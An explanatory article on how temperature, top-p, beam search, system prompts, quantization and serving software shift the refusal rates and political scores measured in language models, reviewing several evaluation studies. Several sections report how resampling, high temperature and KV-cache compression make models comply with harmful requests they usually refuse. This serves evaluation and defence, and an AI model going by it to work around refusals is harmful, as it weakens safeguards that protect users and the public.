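# How decoding settings and system prompts change the values a deployed AI model shows

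## From trained weights to a deployed configuration

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models on very large collections of writing, then train them further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. People ask the finished models many questions that have no neutral answer, such as whether abortion should be legal, which party has the better tax plan, or how to pick a lock. The reply may take a stance, avoid one, or refuse the request. Researchers and journalists read such replies as evidence of the model's values, and they often report the result as a fact about the model, such as that it leans left or refuses too much.

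Training fixes a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. Everything else that shapes a deployed model's answers makes up its *configuration*: the rule for picking words, the hidden instructions placed before the conversation, the tools, and the software that runs the model. Two products can run the same weights under different configurations, and a company can quickly change a product's configuration without changing the weights. Researchers who varied the configuration and held the weights fixed have found effects on value-laden answers ranging from close to zero to very large.

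### How a model picks its next word

Models process text as *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. At each step, the model processes all the text so far, including the hidden instructions, the user's question and any part of the answer it has already written. It then uses its weights to compute a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

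The usual rule first converts the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the *temperature*. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, so the most likely token gets more of the probability. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and shifts probability toward less likely tokens. The tokens keep the same ranking at every temperature. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the most probable token every time, which is called *greedy decoding*.

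Two further rules exclude unlikely tokens. *Top-k sampling* keeps only the k most probable tokens, so k = 1 is the same as greedy decoding. *Top-p sampling* keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few. In an example from older Google documentation, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and top-p is 0.5, so the model picks A or B and excludes C.

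Suppose the reply to a borderline request can open with only two tokens, a refusing one ("Sorry") and a complying one ("Sure"), and the refusing token's logit is higher by 2. The opening matters because the model's scores for the second token depend on the first, and a reply that starts with "Sure" tends to go on and help. With two tokens, the formula for the probability of a refusal simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−2/T)), which gives the following values.

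| Temperature | No cut | Top-p 0.85, applied after temperature | Top-p 0.85, applied before temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 |

Without top-p, the model would comply with about 18 of a thousand such requests at T = 0.5, about 119 at T = 1 and about 269 at T = 2. A top-p of 0.85 makes the change abrupt. At T = 1 the refusing token has a probability of 0.88, which is more than 0.85, so top-p removes the complying token and the model refuses every time. At T = 2 the refusing token has a probability of only 0.73, so both tokens stay. Compliance jumps from zero to 15 percent at a temperature of about 1.15.

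The last column shows why the order of operations matters. Google's older documentation describes applying top-p first and then applying temperature to the remaining tokens. In that order, top-p removes the complying token, so the model can't sample it at any temperature. Two services could therefore run the same weights with the same published settings, T = 2 and top-p 0.85, and the one that applied temperature first would refuse 73 percent of the time while the other would always refuse.

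This arithmetic describes a toy case. Real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens or more, and a reply can start helpfully and become a refusal halfway through. Even greedy decoding can produce different responses to the same prompt in practice. Google's *Experiment with parameter values*, written for the Gemini 1.5 models, describes responses at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible. One cause is that servers process requests in changing groups, which can change the order in which the computer adds rounded numbers. A different order gives slightly different sums, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher.

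Temperature and top-p act on logits that already exist. In the toy case, the logit gap of 2 in favour of refusing keeps refusal the more likely opening at any temperature. Changing the text the model reads, however, changes the logits themselves. If a hidden instruction turned the gap of 2 in favour of refusing into a gap of 1 against it, refusals would fall from 0.88 to 0.27 at T = 1, and from always to never under greedy decoding.

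### The other layers, and who sets them

Most hidden instructions are in the *system prompt*, text that comes before the conversation and that users usually do not see. The developer, the company that trained the model, writes one for its own consumer app. A deployer, a company that builds a product on the model through its *API* (the interface through which software calls a model directly), writes its own. Much of the text in system prompts concerns formatting and tone, but some concerns conduct. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers deployers passages to paste in, one of which tells the model not to add unsolicited warnings, disclaimers or safety checklists about hypothetical risks. Google suggests that deployers who find Gemini 3.5 Flash has become sycophantic (too ready to flatter) add a passage that rules out superlatives and excessive compliments. An evaluator could easily score caution or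 flattery as a trait of the model, even though these passages are meant to let deployers change either one with a few lines.

A deployed model can also take instructions from the files it reads while working. GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to these instructions than earlier models, and OpenAI strongly recommends that developers audit the files for anything that might influence the model's behaviour.

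A *persona* is a character or viewpoint that text in the prompt tells the model to adopt, such as a cheerful shop assistant or a conservative senator. Deployers write personas into system prompts to give a product a personality, users ask for them in role-play, and researchers assign them to see how much a model's answers change to match.

Tools let the model do things beyond writing, such as searching the web or running code. The deployer chooses which tools to connect. In a consumer app, the developer makes that choice, and users may be able to turn tools on or off. Web search probably matters most for value-laden questions because the model reads the pages it finds. An answer about a disputed election then depends partly on what the search engine returned that day. Connecting a tool does not guarantee its use. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*,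 those two models reject any request that tries to force a tool call, so the deployer can offer or withhold web search but cannot make the model use it.

Many current models can write out *reasoning* before they answer. The model then produces its reply from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning too can change the logits of the first visible word. The developer decides which reasoning settings exist, and the deployer picks among them. For the GPT-6 family, the settings range from "none" to "max", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support "none". The default is medium for some versions of Gemini 4 and high for others, so two deployers who never change the setting can end up with different reasoning levels. Claude Fable 5.1 always has reasoning on, and a request to disable it returns an error.

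A model with reasoning enabled may still answer without reasoning. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave short value dilemmas to two Claude models with reasoning effort set to maximum. Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned on 598 of 720 prompts, while Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned on only 127 of 720. A report that says only "reasoning enabled" would omit this difference.

*Quantization* compresses the weights by storing each number in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of the 16 used in training, which saves memory and money. It alters the weights, but whoever runs the model chooses it after training, so it belongs with the configuration. The rounding slightly changes every logit. If it shrank the gap in the refusal example from 2 to 1.8, refusals at T = 1 would fall from 0.88 to 0.86 and greedy decoding would not change. A gap that started at 0.1 might change sign, and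 greedy decoding would then go from always refusing to never refusing. Developers make this choice for models they keep on their own servers, and callers usually can't see it. For *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, the hosting company or hobbyist chooses.

The last component is the serving software, which loads the weights, puts the conversation in the format the model expects and applies the decoding rule. The host, often the developer, runs this software. It can cause behavior that looks from outside like the model's own. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 works alongside safety classifiers, which are programs that screen requests. When a classifier blocks a request, the caller gets a response marked as a refusal, and the deployer can arrange for another model to answer instead. A tester can therefore mistake the classifier's decision or the other model's answer for Claude Fable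 5.1's behavior.

Even the same model name can lead to a different model over time. Since October 8, 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash, according to its API changelog. Anyone who reran an old evaluation under either old name after that date tested a newer model.

### Which developers still let callers set the temperature

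Temperature used to be the easiest part of a configuration to study, because a caller could set it with one number in the request. Developers of the leading closed models have been withdrawing that control. In autumn 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still accepted a custom temperature or a custom top-p, but Anthropic no longer allowed both in one request. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who requested a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5 nano reported an error message that the model supported only the default of 1.

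For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from any request that uses reasoning. Since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, this rules out a custom temperature for both. The restriction does not apply to GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when they run with reasoning off.

Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in its Gemini API on July 21, 2026, and tells developers migrating to Gemini 4 to delete all three. The reason it gave for the Gemini 3 models is that the model "manages its own sampling".

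The clearest statements about decoding settings for recent Claude models come from companies that relay users' requests to them. LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many developers' models in one format, documents that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any non-default temperature or top-p. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the same parameters are "no longer supported and will be ignored". Won and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 exposes no temperature parameter. In one of their experiments, therefore, no temperature setting of theirs could have caused the difference when they added a system prompt.

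The practice extends beyond the three American companies. In its May 2026 documentation, Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, lists one model with a thinking mode whose temperature callers cannot change and whose top-p stays at 0.95. The other models in the table have default temperatures of 0.0, 0.6 and 1.0, so a tester who kept the defaults would have compared them at quite different temperatures.

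For evaluators, a setting that the API ignores is worse than one it rejects. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page states that the model ignores custom temperature, top-k and top-p values, whereas a custom frequency penalty, which discourages repetition, produces an error. A script written in 2024 that sets temperature to 0 will therefore run on Gemini 3.6 Flash without an error, and its author may wrongly report that the model used greedy decoding.

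A closed model still uses some rule, such as sampling at a fixed temperature, to pick each token, but the model's developer now sets that rule. People who run open-weight models on their own machines control every decoding setting, so they can still experiment with temperature. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the results carry over to closed models. Deployers of closed models can instead change the system prompt and the reasoning level. Google advises developers who want more predictable output to write explicit rules into the system instruction.

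### Three ways to measure values in a model's answers

One common method is to send the model a batch of requests and record the share it refuses. The batch needs harmful requests, such as one for help with a nerve agent, and harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. Without the harmless requests, a useless model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The count also depends on how replies are classified. If a reply withholds the dangerous detail but explains the general chemistry, a keyword search, a human rater and a second model acting as judge can classify it differently. A single run is also unreliable, because the model can refuse a request on one run and help with it on the next.

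Opinion questionnaires come from survey research. The tester presents a statement, for example that the government should tax the rich more heavily, and asks for an answer on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Averaging the answers to many items places the model on an axis such as left to right, and allows comparison with any people who have answered the same questionnaire. The format is artificial, because people rarely ask a chatbot for a number from one to five, and a model that would normally write three balanced paragraphs has to choose one option.

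Pairwise forced choices allow only two answers, A or B. Won and colleagues used 18 such dilemmas, some about trade-offs at work and some built on standard psychological inventories of values. They wrote them so that no law or safety rule settled the matter and the two options matched in length and framing. They collected 40 answers per dilemma from each model and swapped the labels in half of them, because models can favour a letter regardless of content. The score for each dilemma is the share of answers that chose a given side. Swapping does not fully solve the problem, because a model that always answers "B" scores exactly one half, the same as a model that weighs the two sides equally.

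What any of these tests can detect depends on the decoding settings. Under greedy decoding, a model that puts 51 percent probability on option A and a model that puts 99 percent on it give the same answer every time. A tester can tell them apart by sampling at T = 1 and repeating the question enough times. With 40 draws, the standard error near one half is about 0.08, so an observed share of 0.5 is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.66. Reading the token probabilities directly would be faster and more exact, but OpenAI also has callers remove that option when the model reasons. On many of the strongest models, testers can only count repeated answers.

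*Measured values* is a more careful term for the resulting numbers than "the model's values". It means the preferences or stances inferred from a model's answers to a test, with no claim about what the model holds inwardly. In the refusal example, the refusal rate fell from 1 to 0.73 while the logits did not change, so it would be odd to say that the model had come to care less about refusing. Won and colleagues take a stronger position. They argue that no single true value exists for a test to recover, because a model's choices depend on the conditions of measurement, and they apply this even to their own readings with reasoning on.

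Not all readings are equally good. If a model keeps choosing the same letter regardless of which option it labels, the test has failed, and its result is not evidence about the model's values under any condition. If the answers follow the content of the options, the reading is valid for the condition that produced it. The term "reading" also leaves open whether models have stable inner preferences. Someone who believes they do can treat differences between configurations as error around those preferences, and someone who believes there is nothing behind the answers can use the same numbers. Either way, the number needs to be reported with the weights, system prompt, and reasoning setting that produced it, along with the decoding settings if the developer discloses them.

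## Refusals resampled at different temperatures and random seeds

Safety tests typically send each harmful request to a model once and record whether it refused. A single run can mislead because the model may refuse a borderline request on one run and comply on another. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing the sampling settings alone could weaken the refusals of open models. Later researchers sent the same requests many times and counted how often the model's decision changed.

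### Twenty answers to each of 876 requests

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B from Alibaba, and Gemma 3 12B from Google. All four are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion weights. The 876 requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 answers. A *seed* is a random number generator's starting number, so a new seed gives new draws from the same probabilities. Larsen used no system prompt and switched off top-p and top-k.

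A further model, the judge, put each answer into one of three classes: refusal, partial help with warnings, or full compliance. From these labels Larsen computed a Safety Stability Index for each request:

SSI = (answers in the most common class) / (all answers)

A request whose 20 answers all fall in one class scores 1. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so it scored 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen also reports a *flip rate*, the share of requests whose answers did not all fall in the same class. A request counts as a flip whether one answer out of 20 differs or the answers split evenly.

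The measured flip rate depends on which model judges the answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, labelled the answers of all four models. Under its labels, the flip rate over 20 answers ranged from 18 percent for Gemma 3 12B to 28 percent for Qwen 3 8B. Llama 3.1 70B labelled the answers of only two models. Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 32 percent of requests under Llama 3.1 70B's labels and 27 percent under Haiku's. The table gives flip rates in percent, based on Haiku's labels.

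| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |

The values in the last column are higher partly because 20 answers are more likely than five to include a stray one. Flip rates from experiments with different numbers of repeats are therefore not comparable.

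By the same labels, the mean stability index within a temperature fell from 0.977 at T = 0 to 0.942 at T = 1. The drop is statistically significant but small, with an effect size of 0.038 on Larsen's measure, which runs from 0 to 1. It is small because most requests got the same treatment every time, although temperature made a lot of difference to a minority.

Copyright requests were overrepresented in that minority. Of the 112 requests that Larsen's keyword search classed as copyright-related, 89 percent had an index below 0.8, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. Requests with danger words such as "bomb" were also somewhat more stable than the rest. Much of the instability concerned whether to reproduce a protected text, where it is less clear that the answer would do harm, so the 28 percent flip rate does not show how often a model would explain bomb-making to a persistent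 user.

The three-way labels also inflate the flip rate, because they count a switch between a refusal and a partial answer as a flip. The rate averaged 24.9 percent across the four models, but fell to 11.4 percent when Larsen merged partial answers with refusals. So on about one request in nine, a model complied fully at least once in 20 tries and refused or answered only partially at least once.

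Larsen measured how misleading a single test of Llama 3.1 8B can be, using labels from Llama 3.1 70B. One answer drawn from the 20 matched the majority class 92.5 percent of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 95.1 percent. At a fixed temperature, a single answer matched the majority of five seeds 98.7 percent of the time at T = 0 and 90.3 percent at T = 1. Greedy decoding gives the most repeatable test, but its result describes only products that also run at T = 0. *Position* (2025), a critique of safety evaluations for language models, lists testing with greedy decoding alone as one of the evaluations' weaknesses.

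Higher temperatures don't always make models less safe. By Llama 3.1 70B's labels, Llama 3.1 8B complied fully with only 3.0 percent of requests at T = 1, its lowest rate at any temperature. Larsen suspects that sampling at this temperature produced less coherent text that didn't help with the request at all. Another possible reason is that when the model's greedy answer to a request is to comply, as it often was for copyrighted text, sampling can only add refusals and partial answers. Those requests could have lowered the overall rate even while compliance rose on others.

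### Why decisions change even at temperature 0

Between 5 and 12 percent of requests were refused under some seeds and answered under others at T = 0, even though greedy decoding draws no random numbers and the seed should have no effect. Larsen found two causes for this variation.

The first is the rounding effect of grouping requests on a server, described in the previous section. Llama 3.1 8B wrote exactly the same text under all five seeds for 73.4 percent of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6 percent. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), an evaluation of how models handle encoded requests, also found that responses varied under greedy decoding, with between 12 and 58 percent repeating exactly from run to run. The verdict changed in only 1.0 to 4.3 percent of cases, and changes in one direction nearly cancelled changes in the other.

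The second cause is the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but Haiku labelled the answers inconsistently for 9 of those requests. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at T = 0 therefore came from the judge. Larsen had not set a temperature for Haiku, so it ran at the API's default of 1.0.

Kadadekar's *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, presented at ICML in 2026, isolates the effect of batching by comparing a model's responses to prompts processed alone and in a batch with others. In the first count, 0.51 percent of safety labels changed with the batch condition, against 0.14 percent of labels on ordinary capability questions. Closer examination of 63 apparent flips found that the model's behaviour had really changed in only 17, which gave a corrected rate of 0.16 percent. When Kadadekar extended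 the test to 15 models, safety labels were no more likely to change than capability labels.

Batching can still cause real flips. On 55 prompts chosen because their scores looked likely to flip, standard serving software reproduced 22 label changes, but there were none with a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch.

Several differences probably explain the gap between 0.16 percent and Larsen's 5 to 12 percent. Larsen ran each request five times, counted a shift from refusal to partial help as a flip, and included many copyright requests. The corrected 0.16 percent rate also excludes scoring errors that remain in Larsen's figures. Neither rate applies to greedy decoding in general, but it makes sense to check the judge for errors before attributing a flip rate of a few percent at T = 0 to the model.

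The grader, the model that decides whether an answer passes, can make verdicts unstable in official tools too. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Aisev called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, and the provider silently applied its default temperature of 1.0. Items near the line between pass and fail changed verdict between identical runs, with disagreement of up to about 50 percent over 20 runs of the same item, so a developer could fail the test on one run and pass on another with the same answers.

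Setting the grader's temperature to 0 made its verdicts more consistent but did not eliminate the variation. In 690 calls across two providers, the grader still changed its verdict on one or two of seven borderline items, even when Tamba forced it to take the most probable token. This fix is also becoming less available, because Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer let callers set a temperature. Tamba recommends reporting how often the grader's verdicts on the same item differ alongside the safety score.

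A noisy grader can still be useful for comparing groups of answers. In a test reported in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), an AI judge scored 30 answers for sycophancy five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of its scores for a single answer grew from 0.07 at T = 0 to 1.01 at T = 1, but the average scores ranked the answers about equally well at every temperature, with a correlation of about 0.88 to the intended ranking. Averaging works less well with a pass/fail cutoff, because a small shift in score can change the result for a borderline answer. Averaging also doesn't remove differences between judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that scores can change with the evaluator even if every answer stays the same.

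### Many flips, little change in the average

If a higher temperature makes a model more likely to answer some requests and less likely to answer others, the overall compliance rate may barely change. For example, a model might answer 20 of 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding, then at a higher temperature refuse 10 of those 20 and answer 10 it had refused before. The compliance rate is 20 percent in both runs, even though the decision changed on 20 of the requests.

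Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found similar instability on a larger scale. They tested nine models at three levels of numerical precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1, collecting about 322,000 responses, or roughly 2,000 per combination. Six judge models assessed the responses. Decision flip rates reached 53.0 percent at T = 1 for the most vulnerable models, even where the average share of harmful requests that succeeded changed only modestly, so reporting only the average would have missed most of the effect.

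Prasad and Pal mainly asked whether two changes that deployers commonly make, compressing a model and raising its sampling temperature, would weaken refusals more together than separately. Compression to 4 bits left the rate of compliance with harmful requests the same or lower in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with and whose rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. An index of how far the combined damage exceeded the sum of the two separate effects ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so the combination was usually no worse than that sum and sometimes milder.

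The results are worse for another kind of compression, in which serving software compresses the model's working memory of the conversation so far, known as the *KV cache*. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with up to 72 billion weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while a standard measure of text quality worsened by only 3 percent, so a deployer who relied on ordinary quality checks would probably not notice the loss. They found no level of compression that was safe for every model.

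Temperature changes the average number of unsafe requests that some models fulfill. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, by training them further on a modest set of ordinary questions and answers. They measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each version fulfilled. The Llama-based models always fulfilled more on average at T = 0.7 than at T = 0. For the Mistral-based models, temperature made no discernible difference.

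Even the Llama result calls for caution. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds, and the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so heavily that someone who had trained only one model could have concluded the opposite. In the most extreme case, the same data and training settings produced a model that fulfilled 73 percent of unsafe requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. Larsen's Llama model, meanwhile, complied least at its highest temperature. Together, these experiments give good evidence that higher temperatures make decisions less repeatable, but they don't establish a general rule about whether higher temperatures make a model more or less compliant on average.

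### Refusals that lose their stock opening

Refusals tend to start the same way. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful requests in one standard set, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". A simple grader can detect refusals by searching for such openings, but this method stops working at higher temperatures.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how this wording changed at T = 2. On requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 43 percent of the samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those, or roughly a fifth of all samples, no longer matched any known refusal phrase. But a panel of three safety models that read the whole answers found that Qwen2.5-7B had kept 93 percent of its refusals. A grader that searched for stock phrases would thus have counted about three times as many lost refusals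 as the panel did, because it would have mistaken changes in phrasing for changes in what the model was willing to do.

Across seven open-weight models and three sets of prompts, an average of 91.9 percent of refusals under greedy decoding remained refusals at a temperature of 2. However, models gave a coherent answer that did not refuse in at least one of ten high-temperature samples for 14.5 to 38.2 percent of the requests they had refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model and the prompts.

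T = 2 is an extreme setting. At T = 1, Howard and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B kept between 98.5 and 99.7 percent of its refusals, while Larsen found that the same model flipped on 23.6 percent of requests. The two figures measure different things. Howard and colleagues started from requests the model had refused and counted how many individual answers were still refusals. Larsen included requests the model sometimes granted, kept partial answers as a separate class, and counted a flip if any one of five answers differed. Howard and colleagues also excluded improbable tokens, while Larsen did not. A deployer who wants to know how many refusals will fail needs the kind of figure Howard and colleagues report.

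Their remedy starts by generating a greedy answer and, after each token, comparing it with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching the list, the software discards it and samples a new answer at the chosen high temperature. If the text matches until the answer ends, the user gets the greedy refusal. Because the discarded text never becomes part of the prompt, requests that don't end in a greedy refusal get exactly the varied answers they would have had without the check.

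With this method, the models kept 98.3 percent of the refusals they made under greedy decoding (T = 0) when the temperature was raised to T = 2. The check added 2.2 to 4.3 percent to the median response time for requests they did not refuse. The method is a modest fix because it protects only refusals the model would make at T = 0. It does not make a model refuse dangerous requests it already helps with under greedy decoding, and it also preserves mistaken refusals, such as refusing to explain how to kill a computer process.

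A variant of the method can often predict a refusal before the model writes anything, by applying a simple classifier to the model's internal numbers at the last token of the prompt. Given one request that a model would refuse under greedy decoding and one it would not, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 99 percent of the time in all seven models. So most of the information about whether the model will refuse is present before the decoding rule picks a token.

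### How often a rare failure turns up

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request 5 percent of the time. If each answer is an independent draw, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 5 percent chance of producing the harmful answer, the chance of getting it at least once in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. The chance is 23 percent in five tries and 40 percent in ten. A user who keeps pressing "regenerate" will more likely than not get the harmful answer within 14 tries.

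If a model fails to refuse 5 percent of the time, a tester who samples three answers will miss the failure 86 times out of 100. The tester needs 59 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Even twenty refusals in a row are compatible, at the usual 95 percent standard, with a true failure rate of almost 14 percent. Larsen recommends at least three samples for a different purpose, finding the model's majority decision. The majority decision of a model that refuses 95 percent of the time is clearly to refuse, but that doesn't establish whether a 5 percent failure rate is acceptable.

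*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) ran safety prompts 100 times each at three temperatures. About 5.5 percent of answers failed at T = 0, 6.8 percent at T = 0.7 and 7.6 percent at T = 1. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 answers is about 68 percent at T = 0 and 79 percent at T = 1.

But those figures are averages over many prompts, and the formula can badly overstate the risk of failure when someone repeats one prompt. Suppose a model always fails on 5 prompts out of 100 and never on the other 95. Its average failure rate is 5 percent, yet trying a randomly chosen prompt 20 times has only a 5 percent chance of producing a failure. The 64 percent would apply to 20 different prompts picked at random, but to 20 attempts at one prompt only if every prompt carried the same risk.

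Larsen's data are much closer to the clustered case. By Claude 3.5 Haiku's labels, about 6 percent of all answers complied fully. If that risk had been the same for every request, about 70 percent of requests would have produced at least one compliant answer in 20. Only 13 percent did, or 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model. Larsen estimated how many attempts a user would need for each of those 454, and the median was two. A person who tries again after a refusal will therefore usually get another refusal, but on a minority of requests will get help almost at once. Identifying those requests requires sampling each request repeatedly, because an average over all requests doesn't show which ones they are.

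### What small open models can show about frontier models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller and weaker than the leading commercial ones. Some of it should still apply to the stronger models. The arithmetic of repeated draws holds for any model that samples its answers, and a grader left at its default temperature is equally noisy whether it grades a strong model or a weak one. The specific rates may not apply, because they depend on how much probability a model assigns to refusing, and a developer with better training data could push that close to 1 for the requests that matter most. The safety classifiers around a commercial product can lower the rate of harmful answers further.

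Larger and newer models are not always steadier. Of the seven models that Howard and colleagues tested, the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, kept the smallest share of its refusals at T = 2 on two of the three prompt sets. It kept 84 percent on the set where it did worst. In the Gemma 4 family, however, the largest of three models did best. A model with 27 billion weights cannot stand in for a frontier system, but the result is evidence against assuming that size will solve the problem.

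Outsiders cannot run Larsen's experiment on most frontier models because the developers no longer let callers choose the temperature. Testers can still repeat a request at the default setting and count the differences between responses. The economics exam study *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) does this with OpenAI's reasoning models and attributes any change between runs to OpenAI's sampling settings. These counts describe the product people use, but they cannot separate the effect of temperature from that of reasoning or batching.

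The few direct measurements on recent commercial models suggest that they differ greatly in how consistent their answers are between runs. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer two survey questions on behalf of the same imagined respondents ten times at T = 0.2. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. These scores measure opinions rather than refusals, and T = 0.2 is a low temperature, so they are weak evidence of how often any of the three would comply with a harmful request.

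The evidence on frontier models' refusals is better for the system prompt than for temperature or seed. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research requests, varied the framing in the system prompt. Refusal rates changed by 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. No experiment that varied only temperature or seed changed a model's average refusal rate by close to 86.7 points.

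## Political and moral questionnaires under different decoding settings

Unlike a refusal test, which counts each decision separately, a questionnaire combines many answers into one or two scores, which can stay the same even when individual answers change. Most researchers who varied temperature on political and moral tests found small effects on the scores, but in one moral dilemma a model's rate of illegal trades rose tenfold.

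The most popular questionnaire for this purpose is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", each with four possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The website turns the answers into an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each from −10 to +10. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object that the test is not a scientific instrument because its makers documented little about how they developed and tested the statements. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) reviewed twelve papers that gave the test to language models and found that eight did not report their generation settings.

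### Four small models on two political tests

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested whether decoding settings change models' scores on political questionnaires. They used four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3), all compressed to 4 bits. Each model took the Political Compass Test and 8 Values, a similar quiz that reports four percentages, including one for equality versus markets. The experiment combined ten wordings of the request for an opinion with two values each of temperature, top-k and the number of beams, for a total of 80 runs of each test per model.

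*Beam search* is a decoding rule that compares whole phrases. It keeps several partial answers, extends each with likely next tokens, and retains the extensions with the highest total probability. The number of beams is the number of partial answers it keeps. Suppose a model opens its answer with "Strongly" with probability 0.5 and with "I" with probability 0.4. It continues "Strongly" with "disagree" 60 percent of the time and "I" with "agree" 90 percent of the time. Greedy decoding picks "Strongly" and ends at "Strongly disagree", which has a total probability of 0.30. Beam search with two beams also follows "I" and finds "I agree", which has a total probability of 0.36. Changing the number of beams can reverse an answer even when decoding involves no randomness.

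Neither temperature nor top-k had a statistically significant effect on any model's scores. Kamal and colleagues name only one decoding effect that was significant, that of beam count on Falcon's Political Compass results. However, their tables show that beam count also significantly affected Llama 3's social score on the Political Compass and, on 8 Values, all four of Falcon's scores, one of Llama 3's and one of Mistral's.

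The wording of the request significantly affected all four models' economic scores but only Gemma's social score. Fine-tuning also had strong effects, even when the training text was unrelated to politics. Training on summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score by 4.3 points. Neutral text shifted scores about as often as political text did, which is a reason to doubt that the tests measure anything like a political conviction.

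The result for temperature is weaker than it looks. On 8 Values, Falcon and Mistral each had the same average scores at both temperatures and both values of top-k, apart from rounding error. Sampling would be very unlikely to produce matching averages. Common software for running open models ignores temperature and top-k unless the user also turns sampling on, so it may never have applied these settings to the two models.

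The statistical test could also have missed a small temperature effect. It compared all the scores at one temperature with all the scores at the other without first removing the differences between wordings, so the large wording effect counted as noise. Even with a better test, not finding a significant effect would not show that there is none. To show that, Kamal and colleagues would have needed to estimate the size of the shift and rule out any shift large enough to matter, such as half a point on the compass. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) is more careful. It reports similar results for 17 prompts at six temperatures, but warns that one answer per prompt and temperature cannot establish that temperature makes no difference.

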